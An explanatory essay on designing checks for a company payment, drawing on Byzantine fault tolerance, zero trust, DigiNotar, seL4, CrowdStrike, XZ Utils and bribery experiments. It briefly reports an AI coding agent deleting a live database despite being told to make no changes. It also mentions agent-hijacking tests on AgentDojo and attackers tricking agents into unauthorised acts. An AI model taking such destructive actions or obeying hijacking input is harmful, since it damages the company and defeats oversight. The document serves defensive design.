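Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, Ben can no longer misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", Anna and Ben can exchange the two documents, see that the commander is a traitor and follow a default they agreed beforehand. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and the signed method gets an order consistently to all loyal lieutenants however many traitors there are. A group that decides by majority vote still needs its honest members to outnumber the traitors, and Lamport gives 2f + 1 as the number of members needed to tolerate f traitors in systems with digital signatures. Tolerating two traitors therefore takes five parties with signatures, compared with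 seven without.

The company could avoid most of this by holding any payment when its checks name different accounts. But a single captured check could then hold up every payment by naming a different account. The extra parties in the Byzantine result let a system keep working while some of its members lie.

Checks can also agree on false information. If the records server gives every check the same false account number, the generals' method ensures only that all the honest checks use that number. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend separate sources, such as several radars in a missile defence system. In the payment example, the signed contract and the telephone call are separate sources.

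### Zero trust

Zero trust is the common form of mutual distrust in company networks. John Kindervag coined the name at the research firm Forrester. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) start by assuming that an attacker is already inside the network.

The older approach to network security resembles an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area then counts as trusted. In a company network with one strong outer wall, an intruder who gets past it can move from machine to machine. Zero trust puts a checkpoint in front of each resource. A request from inside the office has to meet the same standard as one from outside, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. The system grants access for one session at a time, with no more privileges than the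 task needs.

Under these rules the company's agent might have permission to read the accounts mailbox but would need separate permission to change a supplier's record. A thief with the mailbox password could not edit bank details, but a thief who stole an account with permission to edit them could. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on such accounts. They also warn that a company may ask a software agent for less proof of identity than a human administrator, and that an attacker may trick the agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do.

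The name is an overstatement, because the parts of the network still trust two shared components. The policy engine decides on each request, and the policy administrator opens or closes the connection. Anyone who can rewrite the engine's rules or take over the administrator can admit requests that the company would have refused. Rose and colleagues recommend logging every change to these two components and auditing the logs. The components are like the administrator account in the earlier cost example, and the company has to make them expensive to subvert.

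The approach does not require exotic technology. In a later guide, NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products.

### DigiNotar

A signature is useful only if the recipient knows who owns the key that made it. On the web, certificate authorities provide that knowledge. When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents a certificate that ties the name to a key, and the browser accepts it if an authority on its list has signed it. In 2011, any authority on the list could vouch for any website, which is the "any one suffices" rule. An attacker who wanted to impersonate Google could choose the authority with the weakest defences, so adding authorities to the list could make an attack easier but never harder.

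DigiNotar was a Dutch authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its public web servers. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes a network designed for defence in depth. DigiNotar had divided it into 24 segments and kept the servers that managed certificates in a highly secured room, in a segment with no direct internet connection. But the firewall rules contained many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through other machines to reach that segment on 1 July.

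According to the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so the intruder could log in to them all with a single username and weak password. The intruder compromised all eight servers and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. Investigators eventually identified 531 forged certificates.

The checks that should have caught the forgeries depended on the same compromised servers. DigiNotar generally kept its logs there, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so a clean log could not be trusted. Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid, but they did so by asking DigiNotar itself. Its system normally returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of, including that of the forged Google certificate.

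A routine check on 19 July turned up 128 forged certificates. DigiNotar revoked them and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. For weeks in August, attackers used a forged Google certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, though that is only a rough guide to the number of people. The attack came to light after Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user about the certificate and the user posted about it on a Google forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

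One barrier may have held because the shared password could not open a vault. To sign a certificate, a server needed a key inside a separate hardware module, which staff activated with a smartcard. The smartcard for the authority that served retail card payments reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have issued certificates in that authority's name, even though the intruder controlled its server.

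Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The company went bankrupt. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack at once to customers or the government.

### Letting outsiders check the authorities

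The breach prompted engineers to create Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. The logs let other people find a false certificate but do not prevent an authority from issuing one, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling state in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, and so can anybody else.

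The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. Each log uses a hash function to turn every entry into a short fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one is left. Changing any entry changes this final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only the other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one from that certificate. That takes at most three fingerprints for a log of seven certificates and about 30 for a log of a billion.

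Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to log the certificates they issue. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Firefox has required it on desktop since version 135. Many browsers require proof from at least two logs. An attacker who takes control of an authority must therefore either publish the forged certificate or subvert two logs as well. Publication may not stop a quick attack, since the attacker can use the certificate until somebody notices it and browsers stop accepting it.

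The logs also need checking, because a dishonest operator could show one version of a log to browsers and another to website owners, much as the treacherous commander gives each lieutenant a different order. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must still treat each log as a trusted third party until engineers finish developing ways to compare what different users see.

Certificate logs also help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that the internet company Cloudflare runs for looking up website addresses. Cloudflare had not authorised them. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities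 included Fina, but the lists kept by Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not.

Fina had entered the certificates in the public logs, although most of the programs that use the service do not require certificates to be logged. Cloudflare runs such a log and advertises its ability to monitor them, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Outsiders spotted the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports sent through its vulnerability disclosure programme and began to investigate only after a third report appeared on a public mailing list.

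## When is a single trusted gatekeeper the better design?

Even with layered checks, a company has to trust some component, such as the software that counts the approvals. The best argument for a single gatekeeper is that if such a component is small enough, someone can examine all of it and find out whether it can be trusted.

### A gate small enough to check

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but could not stop a legitimate user from writing a program that took over the operating system. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed sending every access through one gate, called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor looks up what that program's user may do, and allows or refuses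 the request.

No program may be able to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the gate would not have helped, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

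Hiring experts to attack the system could not replace analysing it. Every such team that Anderson's panel knew of had broken in. The panel argued that if a team had failed, the owner would have learned only that this team had found no way in.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a gatekeeper should be small, a principle they call economy of mechanism. Ordinary use does not reveal a mistake that lets the wrong people in, because ordinary users don't try to open things they have no right to. Somebody has to look for such mistakes by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

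In the payment example, the company could put a short program between its systems and the bank that only allows payments to accounts on a list of verified suppliers. If the agent has no other route to the bank, even a perfect forgery cannot make the agent pay an account that isn't on the list. A programmer might read the whole program in an afternoon. The thief's best remaining option is to get an account onto the list, so the company still has to decide who may change the list.

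### What a proof covers

The best-known gate of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs can reach. The version that Klein, Andronick and colleagues described in *seL4* had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler. They specified exactly what the kernel should do and proved that the C code does it, with a computer checking every step. Later proofs show that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design.

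The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, and small defects in every kind of unverified code within the versions that the proofs do cover. This suggests that the verified code's record is due to the proof and not just to careful programmers.

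seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which its proofs depend. These include that the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it, and that about 340 lines of assembler on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

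The specification can also be wrong. Ghanem points out that a proof checks a program against its stated requirements, and that only the people the system serves can decide whether those requirements are right. A proof of the company's short program could guarantee that money goes only to accounts on the list, but not that an account on the list belongs to the supplier. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

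Verification used to be too laborious for most software, but AI is making it easier. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes proofs about xv6, a small operating system, that AI agents helped to write. Nobody had to read the agents' proofs, because a separate program checked them. The human researchers still had to plan the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor, which such proofs assume is correct.

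AI is also making it cheaper to find flaws in large, unverified gatekeepers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of the company's system found and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give a local user more control of the machine than that user should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Defenders can use such a system to repair the kernel, but an attacker with a similar one needs only one unpatched flaw.

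A verified gate can also contain a program that nobody knows how to verify. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes AI agents that run on seL4. Each agent and tool has its own compartment, and the kernel enforces which tools an agent may use. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to hijack agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The kernel blocked most attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. But it cannot detect whether an agent is using a permitted tool for a good purpose, so a company would still need other checks.

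### Accountability, speed and cost

If one finance director approves every payment, everyone knows who must answer for a bad one, whereas with four checks each person involved can blame the other three. The political scientist Scott Sagan has described how guards may relax because they count on other guards. Ghanem argues that people also take more care over a decision when they expect to have to justify it.

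A company can make one person responsible for several checks without having that person approve every payment. In Ghanem's scheme, a named owner answers for the whole system, sets its rules and can stop it, while other people and programs make the individual decisions. Making a single approver responsible achieves little if that person lacks the time or knowledge to judge each request.

Speed is a stronger argument. If a computer on the company's network is sending data to a thief, waiting for two managers to agree may mean losing the data. Ghanem proposes that a responsible person decide beforehand which actions a program may take alone, and within what limits. The program can then disconnect the computer at once, and people can review a sample of its decisions later. This suits actions that are quick to undo. Actions outside the limits wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the program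 may not take them.

When there are a great many actions, Ghanem also expects reviewing a sample to catch more errors than having people approve every one, because people who approve a long stream of mostly correct decisions stop looking closely. Nobody has tested this directly, though research on complacency among people who supervise machines supports it.

A single reliable gatekeeper can also remove the expense of keeping systems separate. The Air Force had no computer that could keep information at different levels of secrecy apart, so it paid for separate machines and cleared every user of a machine for the most secret information on it. Anderson's panel estimated that its proposed programme might cut the cost of running the systems that handled classified data by 20 to 40 per cent. The panel was recommending the programme, so its estimate may have been generous.

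### The argument against many weak layers

OscarD (2025) objects in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people nearly always recommend layers without considering the drawbacks. Money spent on a fifth layer can't be used to strengthen the first. More parts also make the system harder to understand and give an attacker more places to look for a mistake. And a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD's example is a government hacking team that knows of flaws nobody else has discovered. A company could add many ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs without doing much to stop such a team.

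Suppose the company can afford either three cheap checks or one expensive one. An ordinary thief gets past each cheap check 20 per cent of the time and the expensive one 1 per cent of the time. If the cheap checks are independent, the thief gets past all three only 0.8 per cent of the time, so they are slightly better. But suppose an expert gets past each cheap check 95 per cent of the time and the expensive one 5 per cent. The expert gets past all three cheap checks 86 per cent of the time, so the expensive one is clearly the better purchase.

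In a comment on the post, a reader called zeshen said that safety engineers add barriers because even a good one can fail, and don't see this as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice. Each is right about a different situation. A telephone call that takes a few minutes doesn't reduce the money available for the expensive check, but a second AI model might use up that money.

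The argument also assumes that the same skill defeats every layer. That is often true of software, but an expert who can break into any computer in the company may still be unable to answer the supplier's telephone. At DigiNotar, the intruder who controlled every certificate server reportedly could not use a key whose smartcard stayed in a vault. Three weak checks that require different abilities may therefore stop an expert who would get past three firewalls. OscarD accepts that layers remain very useful if they fail for different reasons, even when each is unlikely to stop the attack.

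OscarD would also much prefer to show that a superintelligent AI system is safe with one strong and fairly simple argument, whose steps are easy to check, than with several vague ones. The same preference leads engineers to use a reference monitor. Several vague arguments may share an unstated mistake that a reader could find if the steps were spelled out precisely.

For many decisions, though, no such argument exists. Nobody can write an exact definition of a fraudulent message and prove that the company's agent will always recognise one. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that this is especially difficult in security because the aim is to prevent every unauthorised use, so a complete argument would have to anticipate every possible threat. The company can prove that its payment program follows the list of suppliers, but must rely on fallible judgement to decide who belongs on it.

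OscarD concedes that strong arguments are hard to come by, and that even a convincing one may contain an unnoticed flaw. Suppose an argument shows that a gate misses one in a million harmful requests, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the gate misses 10 per cent. The overall miss rate is then about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the rate in the argument. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so lowering the argument's rate to one in ten million would make almost no difference. Adding a second check that misses 5 per cent of harmful requests would cut the overall rate to about 0.005 per cent, provided the check doesn't depend on the same argument.

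### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A layer of defence can also cause damage. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can block malicious programs but a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers an update with new patterns for Falcon to look for, and machines around the world began to crash. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices were affected. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but the customers who relied on this one supplier included hospitals and airlines.

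According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update got past several checks. A definitions file specified that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information for a certain kind of pattern, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but caused no trouble in testing. The test patterns accepted any value for the twenty-first item, as did the first patterns sent to customers, so Falcon never had to read it. One pattern in the July update required a particular value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing item. CrowdStrike's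 program for validating new patterns missed the error because it also assumed there would be 21 items.

The checks relied on the same definitions file, which was wrong. Trying the update on a few ordinary machines would very likely have exposed the fault, because a crash would have been visible despite the error in the file. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and letting customers choose when to install them.

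So the outage is a reason to ask what a new layer can break before adding it, but the remedy was itself another layer, of a different kind. A company can limit the danger by giving each check as little power as possible. In the payment example, the second model needs permission to hold a payment, but not to edit supplier records or send money. Without those extra permissions, the worst mistake it can make is to delay a payment.

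### XZ Utils, 2024

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but an attacker can set out to become the gatekeeper. XZ Utils is free software for compressing data. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on it. For years the project depended mostly on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin.

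*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records what happened next. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby and he had limited capacity for it. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Tan waited another 11 months before adding a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

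Tan's position also weakened a check outside the project. Google runs a service that automatically tests free software for faults, and Tan asked for part of its testing of XZ to be turned off. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automated program marked the request as ready to accept because it came from a recognised maintainer, so the service relied partly on the approval of the person whose work it was testing.

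Andres Freund, a programmer who says he is not a security researcher, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on his test systems had become slow. In Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a rejected login takes 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster. He published his warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first tampered release. By then that release had reached some test versions of Linux and one regular one, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, he had apparently caught the backdoor before anyone could use it.

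Independently comparing the release with the public source code would have exposed the backdoor. Freund found that one necessary part was only in the packages Tan had prepared for release. Somebody else could have built a package from the public code and rejected any release that did not match it. The match would have to be exact, because maintainers often add harmless files to releases, so one more would not have looked suspicious. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building XZ from the public source on 28 March, the day Freund privately reported the problem.

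An attacker who expected this comparison could put the whole attack in the public code instead. To catch that, a second person would have to read each change before the project accepted it, as Lins and colleagues suggest. The reviewer could not be one of Tan's invented identities, and would have to closely examine files that looked like ordinary test data. Lins and colleagues also suggest public logs of releases, but these would have helped less. Like certificate logs, they expose unauthorised releases, and Tan was authorised to publish.

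AI models may make such reviews cheaper. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified the changes in the tampered release as malicious, working from summaries of how it differed from an earlier release. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified the changes as harmless when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it was given GPT-5's. The test took place after the XZ backdoor had been discovered, and the models may have learned about it in training.

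Lins and colleagues note that bribing an existing maintainer may be cheaper than spending years creating a false one. They recommend paying maintainers properly, partly because a secure income makes them more expensive to bribe. But as more systems relied on XZ, an attacker could justify spending more money and time on compromising it.

### Choosing between the designs

Ghanem proposes judging each action separately, by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action is reversible, how soon the decision is due, whether an independent method can verify it, and how far an adversary can influence it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. He describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to make no changes. The company recovered its data because a copy existed.

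For the 200,000-pound transfer to a new account, most of the conditions favour several checks. Nobody can prove that the message is genuine, a thief could afford to bribe the approver, the supplier can wait a day, and the bank may never recover the money. One check is enough for a 40-pound stationery order from a regular supplier.

The company can also combine the designs, using several independent checks to test whether the request is genuine and one small, verified program to block payment until every check has passed.

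| Condition | Favours a single gatekeeper | Favours several checks |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone verify the gate? | Yes, a proof or full inspection covers what matters | No, the decision depends on human judgement or an AI model |
| How valuable is the gate as a target? | An attacker who captures it gains little | Capturing it would repay a large bribe or years of effort |
| How fast must the decision be? | The harm would happen before a second check could respond | Each check has time to verify the request for itself |
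| What does a false alarm cost? | Blocking a harmless action is expensive or dangerous | Somebody can clear a blocked action cheaply |
| Can somebody reverse an error? | Yes, quickly and completely | No, or only at great cost |

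## Do two people resist bribery better than one?

A second approver protects the company against bribery only if they would still refuse after the first has agreed. If each of two approvers would take a bribe 25 per cent of the time, and each decides independently, both will take it only about 6 per cent of the time. Economists have tested this reasoning in the laboratory, but in the most detailed experiment, pairs of officials completed corrupt deals nearly twice as often as single officials did.

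### The bribery game

Several of the experiments adapt a game from *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999). One player can offer money to another, who plays a public official and can return a favour that harms other people. No court would enforce such a deal, so each player has to rely on the other. Abbink and colleagues found that players formed bribery relationships anyway, and that the harm to others had no apparent effect on their behaviour.

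Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a version with three stages, in which each unit of play money was worth five euro cents. The briber first offers between 0 and 12 units. The experimenter triples the offer, on the grounds that money means more to a poor official than to a rich client. The official then accepts or rejects it. An official who accepts finally chooses between doing the favour and keeping the money without doing anything for it. For an offer of b units, one round ends in one of three ways:

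| Official's choice | Briber ends with | Official ends with | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the bribe | 12 − b | 12 + b | +2b |
| Accept it and do nothing | 12 − b | 12 + 3b | −4 |
| Accept it and do the favour | 28 − b | 8 + 3b | −24 |

The "public" was either four other participants in the room or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The public always lost more from the favour than the briber and the official gained.

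A purely selfish official would never do the favour in the last round, because doing nothing pays 4 units more. A briber who expects this offers nothing in the last round. The official then has no reason to earn goodwill in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bribery in this game therefore depends on trust. Schikora kept the same people together for ten rounds, which gave them time to build it.

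The 192 participants played one of four versions. In two versions, each official decided alone, either with the same briber throughout or with two bribers in the group. In the other two, a pair of officials decided jointly, voting separately at first. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute before a final vote. The honest choice prevailed unless both officials voted for the corrupt one.

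| Who decided | What each official received | Average offer | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | The whole tripled bribe | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, two bribers in the group | The whole tripled bribe | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials, one briber | The whole tripled bribe each | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials, two bribers | Half the tripled bribe each | 4.15 | 42% |

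Giving both officials the whole bribe is unrealistic, but it let Schikora separate the effect of deciding together from that of sharing the money. Sharing seems to have reduced corruption a little, from 47 to 42 per cent, although bribers made larger offers to compensate. That difference could be due to chance, but the differences between single officials and pairs are less likely to be.

The rate of 47 per cent means that deciding together changed what people did. Correlation between the two officials cannot explain it, because even two officials who always made the same choice would be only as corrupt as one official.

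Nearly all of the extra corruption among pairs came from officials who first voted against doing the favour, and could have stopped it, but changed their minds. In the first vote, both officials supported the favour in about 24 per cent of transactions when each received the whole bribe, and in about 22 per cent when they shared it. If those votes had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials. But the two disagreed at first in 32 per cent of transactions when each received the whole bribe, and the honest official gave way in 73 per cent of those cases. When they shared the bribe, they disagreed in 39 per cent of transactions, and the honest official gave way in 53 per cent of those.

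Schikora also read the messages. Of 132 statements, 56 per cent argued for ways to profit from the briber. Most of these urged the other official to do the favour so that the offers would continue, and some proposed refusing a small offer to get a bigger one next time. Only about 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. When somebody did, an argument for continuing the deal followed in more than three quarters of cases, and 82 per cent of those conversations ended in corruption.

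Pairs also responded more to the size of the bribe. In Schikora's statistical model, an offer of 2 units has a 15 per cent chance of leading to a corrupt deal with one official and a 9 per cent chance with two who each receive the whole bribe. At 8 units, the chances are 56 and 72 per cent. Two officials may have been slightly safer against small bribes, but most of the differences for small bribes are too small to be sure of.

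The game makes single officials look better than they might elsewhere, because an official could take the bribe and do nothing in return, which spared the public most of the harm. Pairs differed partly in that they kept their corrupt promises more often. A thief who pays the approver only after the transfer has gone through could not be cheated this way.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found that the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve, increases corruption, reduces it or makes no difference.

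Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* that groups were more corrupt than individuals, among both bribers and officials and in both China and Germany. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The data record, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), lists 504 students at universities in Kassel and Nankai. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the players repeated the game.

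In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that the four-eyes principle significantly lowered corruption, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. When they added an intermediary who knew the smallest bribe the official would accept, the benefit disappeared. This fits their explanation, because such an intermediary could remove the bribers' uncertainty.

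The most obvious difference between these studies is whether participants could talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that the groups in Schikora's experiment and in that of Bühren and colleagues could, while the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's could not. In an experiment with 177 people at the University of Passau, Horten tested whether communication matters. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it, and in one version they could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

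Without the chat, each official accepted 50 per cent of bribes, and both accepted in 25 per cent of cases, exactly the rate expected if they decided independently. With the chat, each accepted 52 per cent, but both accepted in 41 per cent of cases, compared with the 27 per cent expected if they decided independently. Talking hardly changed how willing the officials were to take a bribe. It mainly helped them make the same choice, so they also refused together more often. This differs from Schikora's experiment, in which the corrupt official often converted the honest one.

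I would not put much weight on Horten's exact numbers. The study was a student's seminar project, participants received snacks instead of money, and the only harm to society was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. Bribers also made fewer offers when the officials could talk, for no clear reason. Of all the chances to bribe, 22 per cent ended in corruption when the officials could talk and 17 per cent when they could not, a gap that could easily be chance. But the direction fits Toennesen (2023), which repeated a well-known experiment on joint cheating and found that people cheated more when they could communicate.

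The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. In Schikora's game, ten rounds with the same people gave officials a reason to honour a corrupt deal, since the briber could stop paying. Yet Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found a benefit from the second person only when the game was repeated. Their two bribers could not plan together, so each may have needed several rounds to learn that the other would not go along.

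It also matters whether the second person is on the briber's side or the official's. Two bribers who must agree are like two managers at a firm that is tempted to pay a bribe for a contract. The company in the payment example has several approvers facing one thief, so Schikora's design is closer to its problem. Horten proposes the experiment that would help most, a comparison of one official, two who can talk to each other, and two who cannot.

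### From students to institutions

Schikora's participants earned about 14 euros on average, and nobody could lose a job or go to prison. The instructions never mentioned bribery and called the choices "keep", "distribute" and "re-transfer", although Schikora cites earlier research in which such wording made no significant difference. Only 28 pairs of officials took part, so the exact percentages would probably change in a repeat experiment.

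Unlike real approvers, an honest official in the experiment could veto the deal but also could not report the other official or the briber. A bank employee who suggests a fraud to a colleague takes a serious risk, because the colleague may go to the police, and a briber faces the same risk when choosing whom to approach. Schikora's game removed this danger by introducing the two officials to each other and giving them a private, anonymous channel. On the other hand, the game assigned partners, whereas a corrupt employee can spend years working out which colleague might agree.

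For these reasons, I think the experiments are good evidence that a veto can fail when its holder talks privately with someone who profits from the deal. But they give little reason to think that a company with one approver would see more fraud if it hired a second.

Insiders do conspire. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes. In 1998 a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible.

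The 10 per cent figure does not show how well two-person rules work. Most of the other crimes may have needed only one insider because the site let one person act alone, or two-person rules may have stopped many conspiracies that never reached the database. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many people tried.

### Making collusion expensive

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, models when a supervisor will collude with a worker. In the model, an owner hires the supervisor to watch the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker would pay to hide, and can conceal this evidence but not invent it. The owner can prevent a bribe by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as anything the worker could offer.

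A simplified version for the payment example shows what a second approver adds. Suppose a theft is worth S to the thief, n approvers each have proof of the attempted fraud, and the first to report it receives a reward r. The thief must offer each of them at least r for their silence, so the theft is not worth attempting if:

n × r > S

With one approver and 200,000 pounds at stake, the reward for reporting an attempted theft has to exceed 200,000 pounds to make bribery unprofitable. With two approvers it has to exceed 100,000, and with five, 40,000, because the thief has to offer each approver more than the reward. The company pays only one reward, and only if somebody attempts a theft and an approver reports it.

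This changes if the five approvers can make a deal among themselves. Reporting the thief would earn the group only one reward, so they could agree to stay silent for slightly more than 40,000 pounds and share it. The total bribe needed falls from 200,000 to about 40,000 pounds, the same as for a single approver. Any member could still betray the others and collect the whole reward, so they need to trust one another. People build that trust by talking privately and dealing with one another repeatedly, and Schikora's officials had the opportunity to do both.

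*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, models two regulators who each learn only part of what a firm wants to hide. Because neither regulator knows everything the firm stands to gain, it is harder for the firm and a regulator to agree on a bribe, and cheaper for the government to prevent one. The benefit of dividing supervision depends on the regulators not colluding with each other.

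Theory and experiments suggest staff rotation as one remedy, because it breaks up relationships before much trust develops. In a 2004 experiment, Klaus Abbink matched bribers with new officials every round, and both the bribes and the harmful decisions they bought declined. But a new approver knows the suppliers less well, and a patient thief can wait until the rota reaches somebody weak, so rotating two approvers is safer than rotating one.

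The company can also give approvers separate information. If one reads the invoice and another telephones the supplier, the first cannot promise the thief that the supplier will confirm the invoice. Choosing the second approver at random after the request arrives would add the kind of uncertainty that seems to have deterred bribers in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, as long as nobody leaks the list of approvers to the thief.

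Removing the private channel is probably the easiest change. In Schikora's procedure, the honest official saw that the other disagreed and was asked twice to reconsider. A company could instead treat the first refusal as final, or send a disagreement to a third person who has not spoken to either approver. Approvers still need to warn one another about suspicious messages, but they can do so in a shared log that an auditor reads.

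A large reward for reporting bribery gives an approver who can fake evidence a reason to stage an attempt with a friend. Tirole's model excludes this possibility by assumption. The company should therefore pay only for evidence it can verify, such as a recorded offer or a traceable payment.

None of these incentives works well against threats. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004, as Bunn and Sagan describe, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help steal 26 million pounds. The managers did not need to trust each other or the thieves to go along with the theft. The two-person rule meant only that the thieves had to take two families hostage instead of one.

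### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways.

One is by introducing new common-mode errors, failures of one component that disable the others. An extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine can keep the aircraft flying if the first stops. But any engine can also explode and destroy the rest, and each additional engine adds to that risk. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine fails with probability p, the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is:

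1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ

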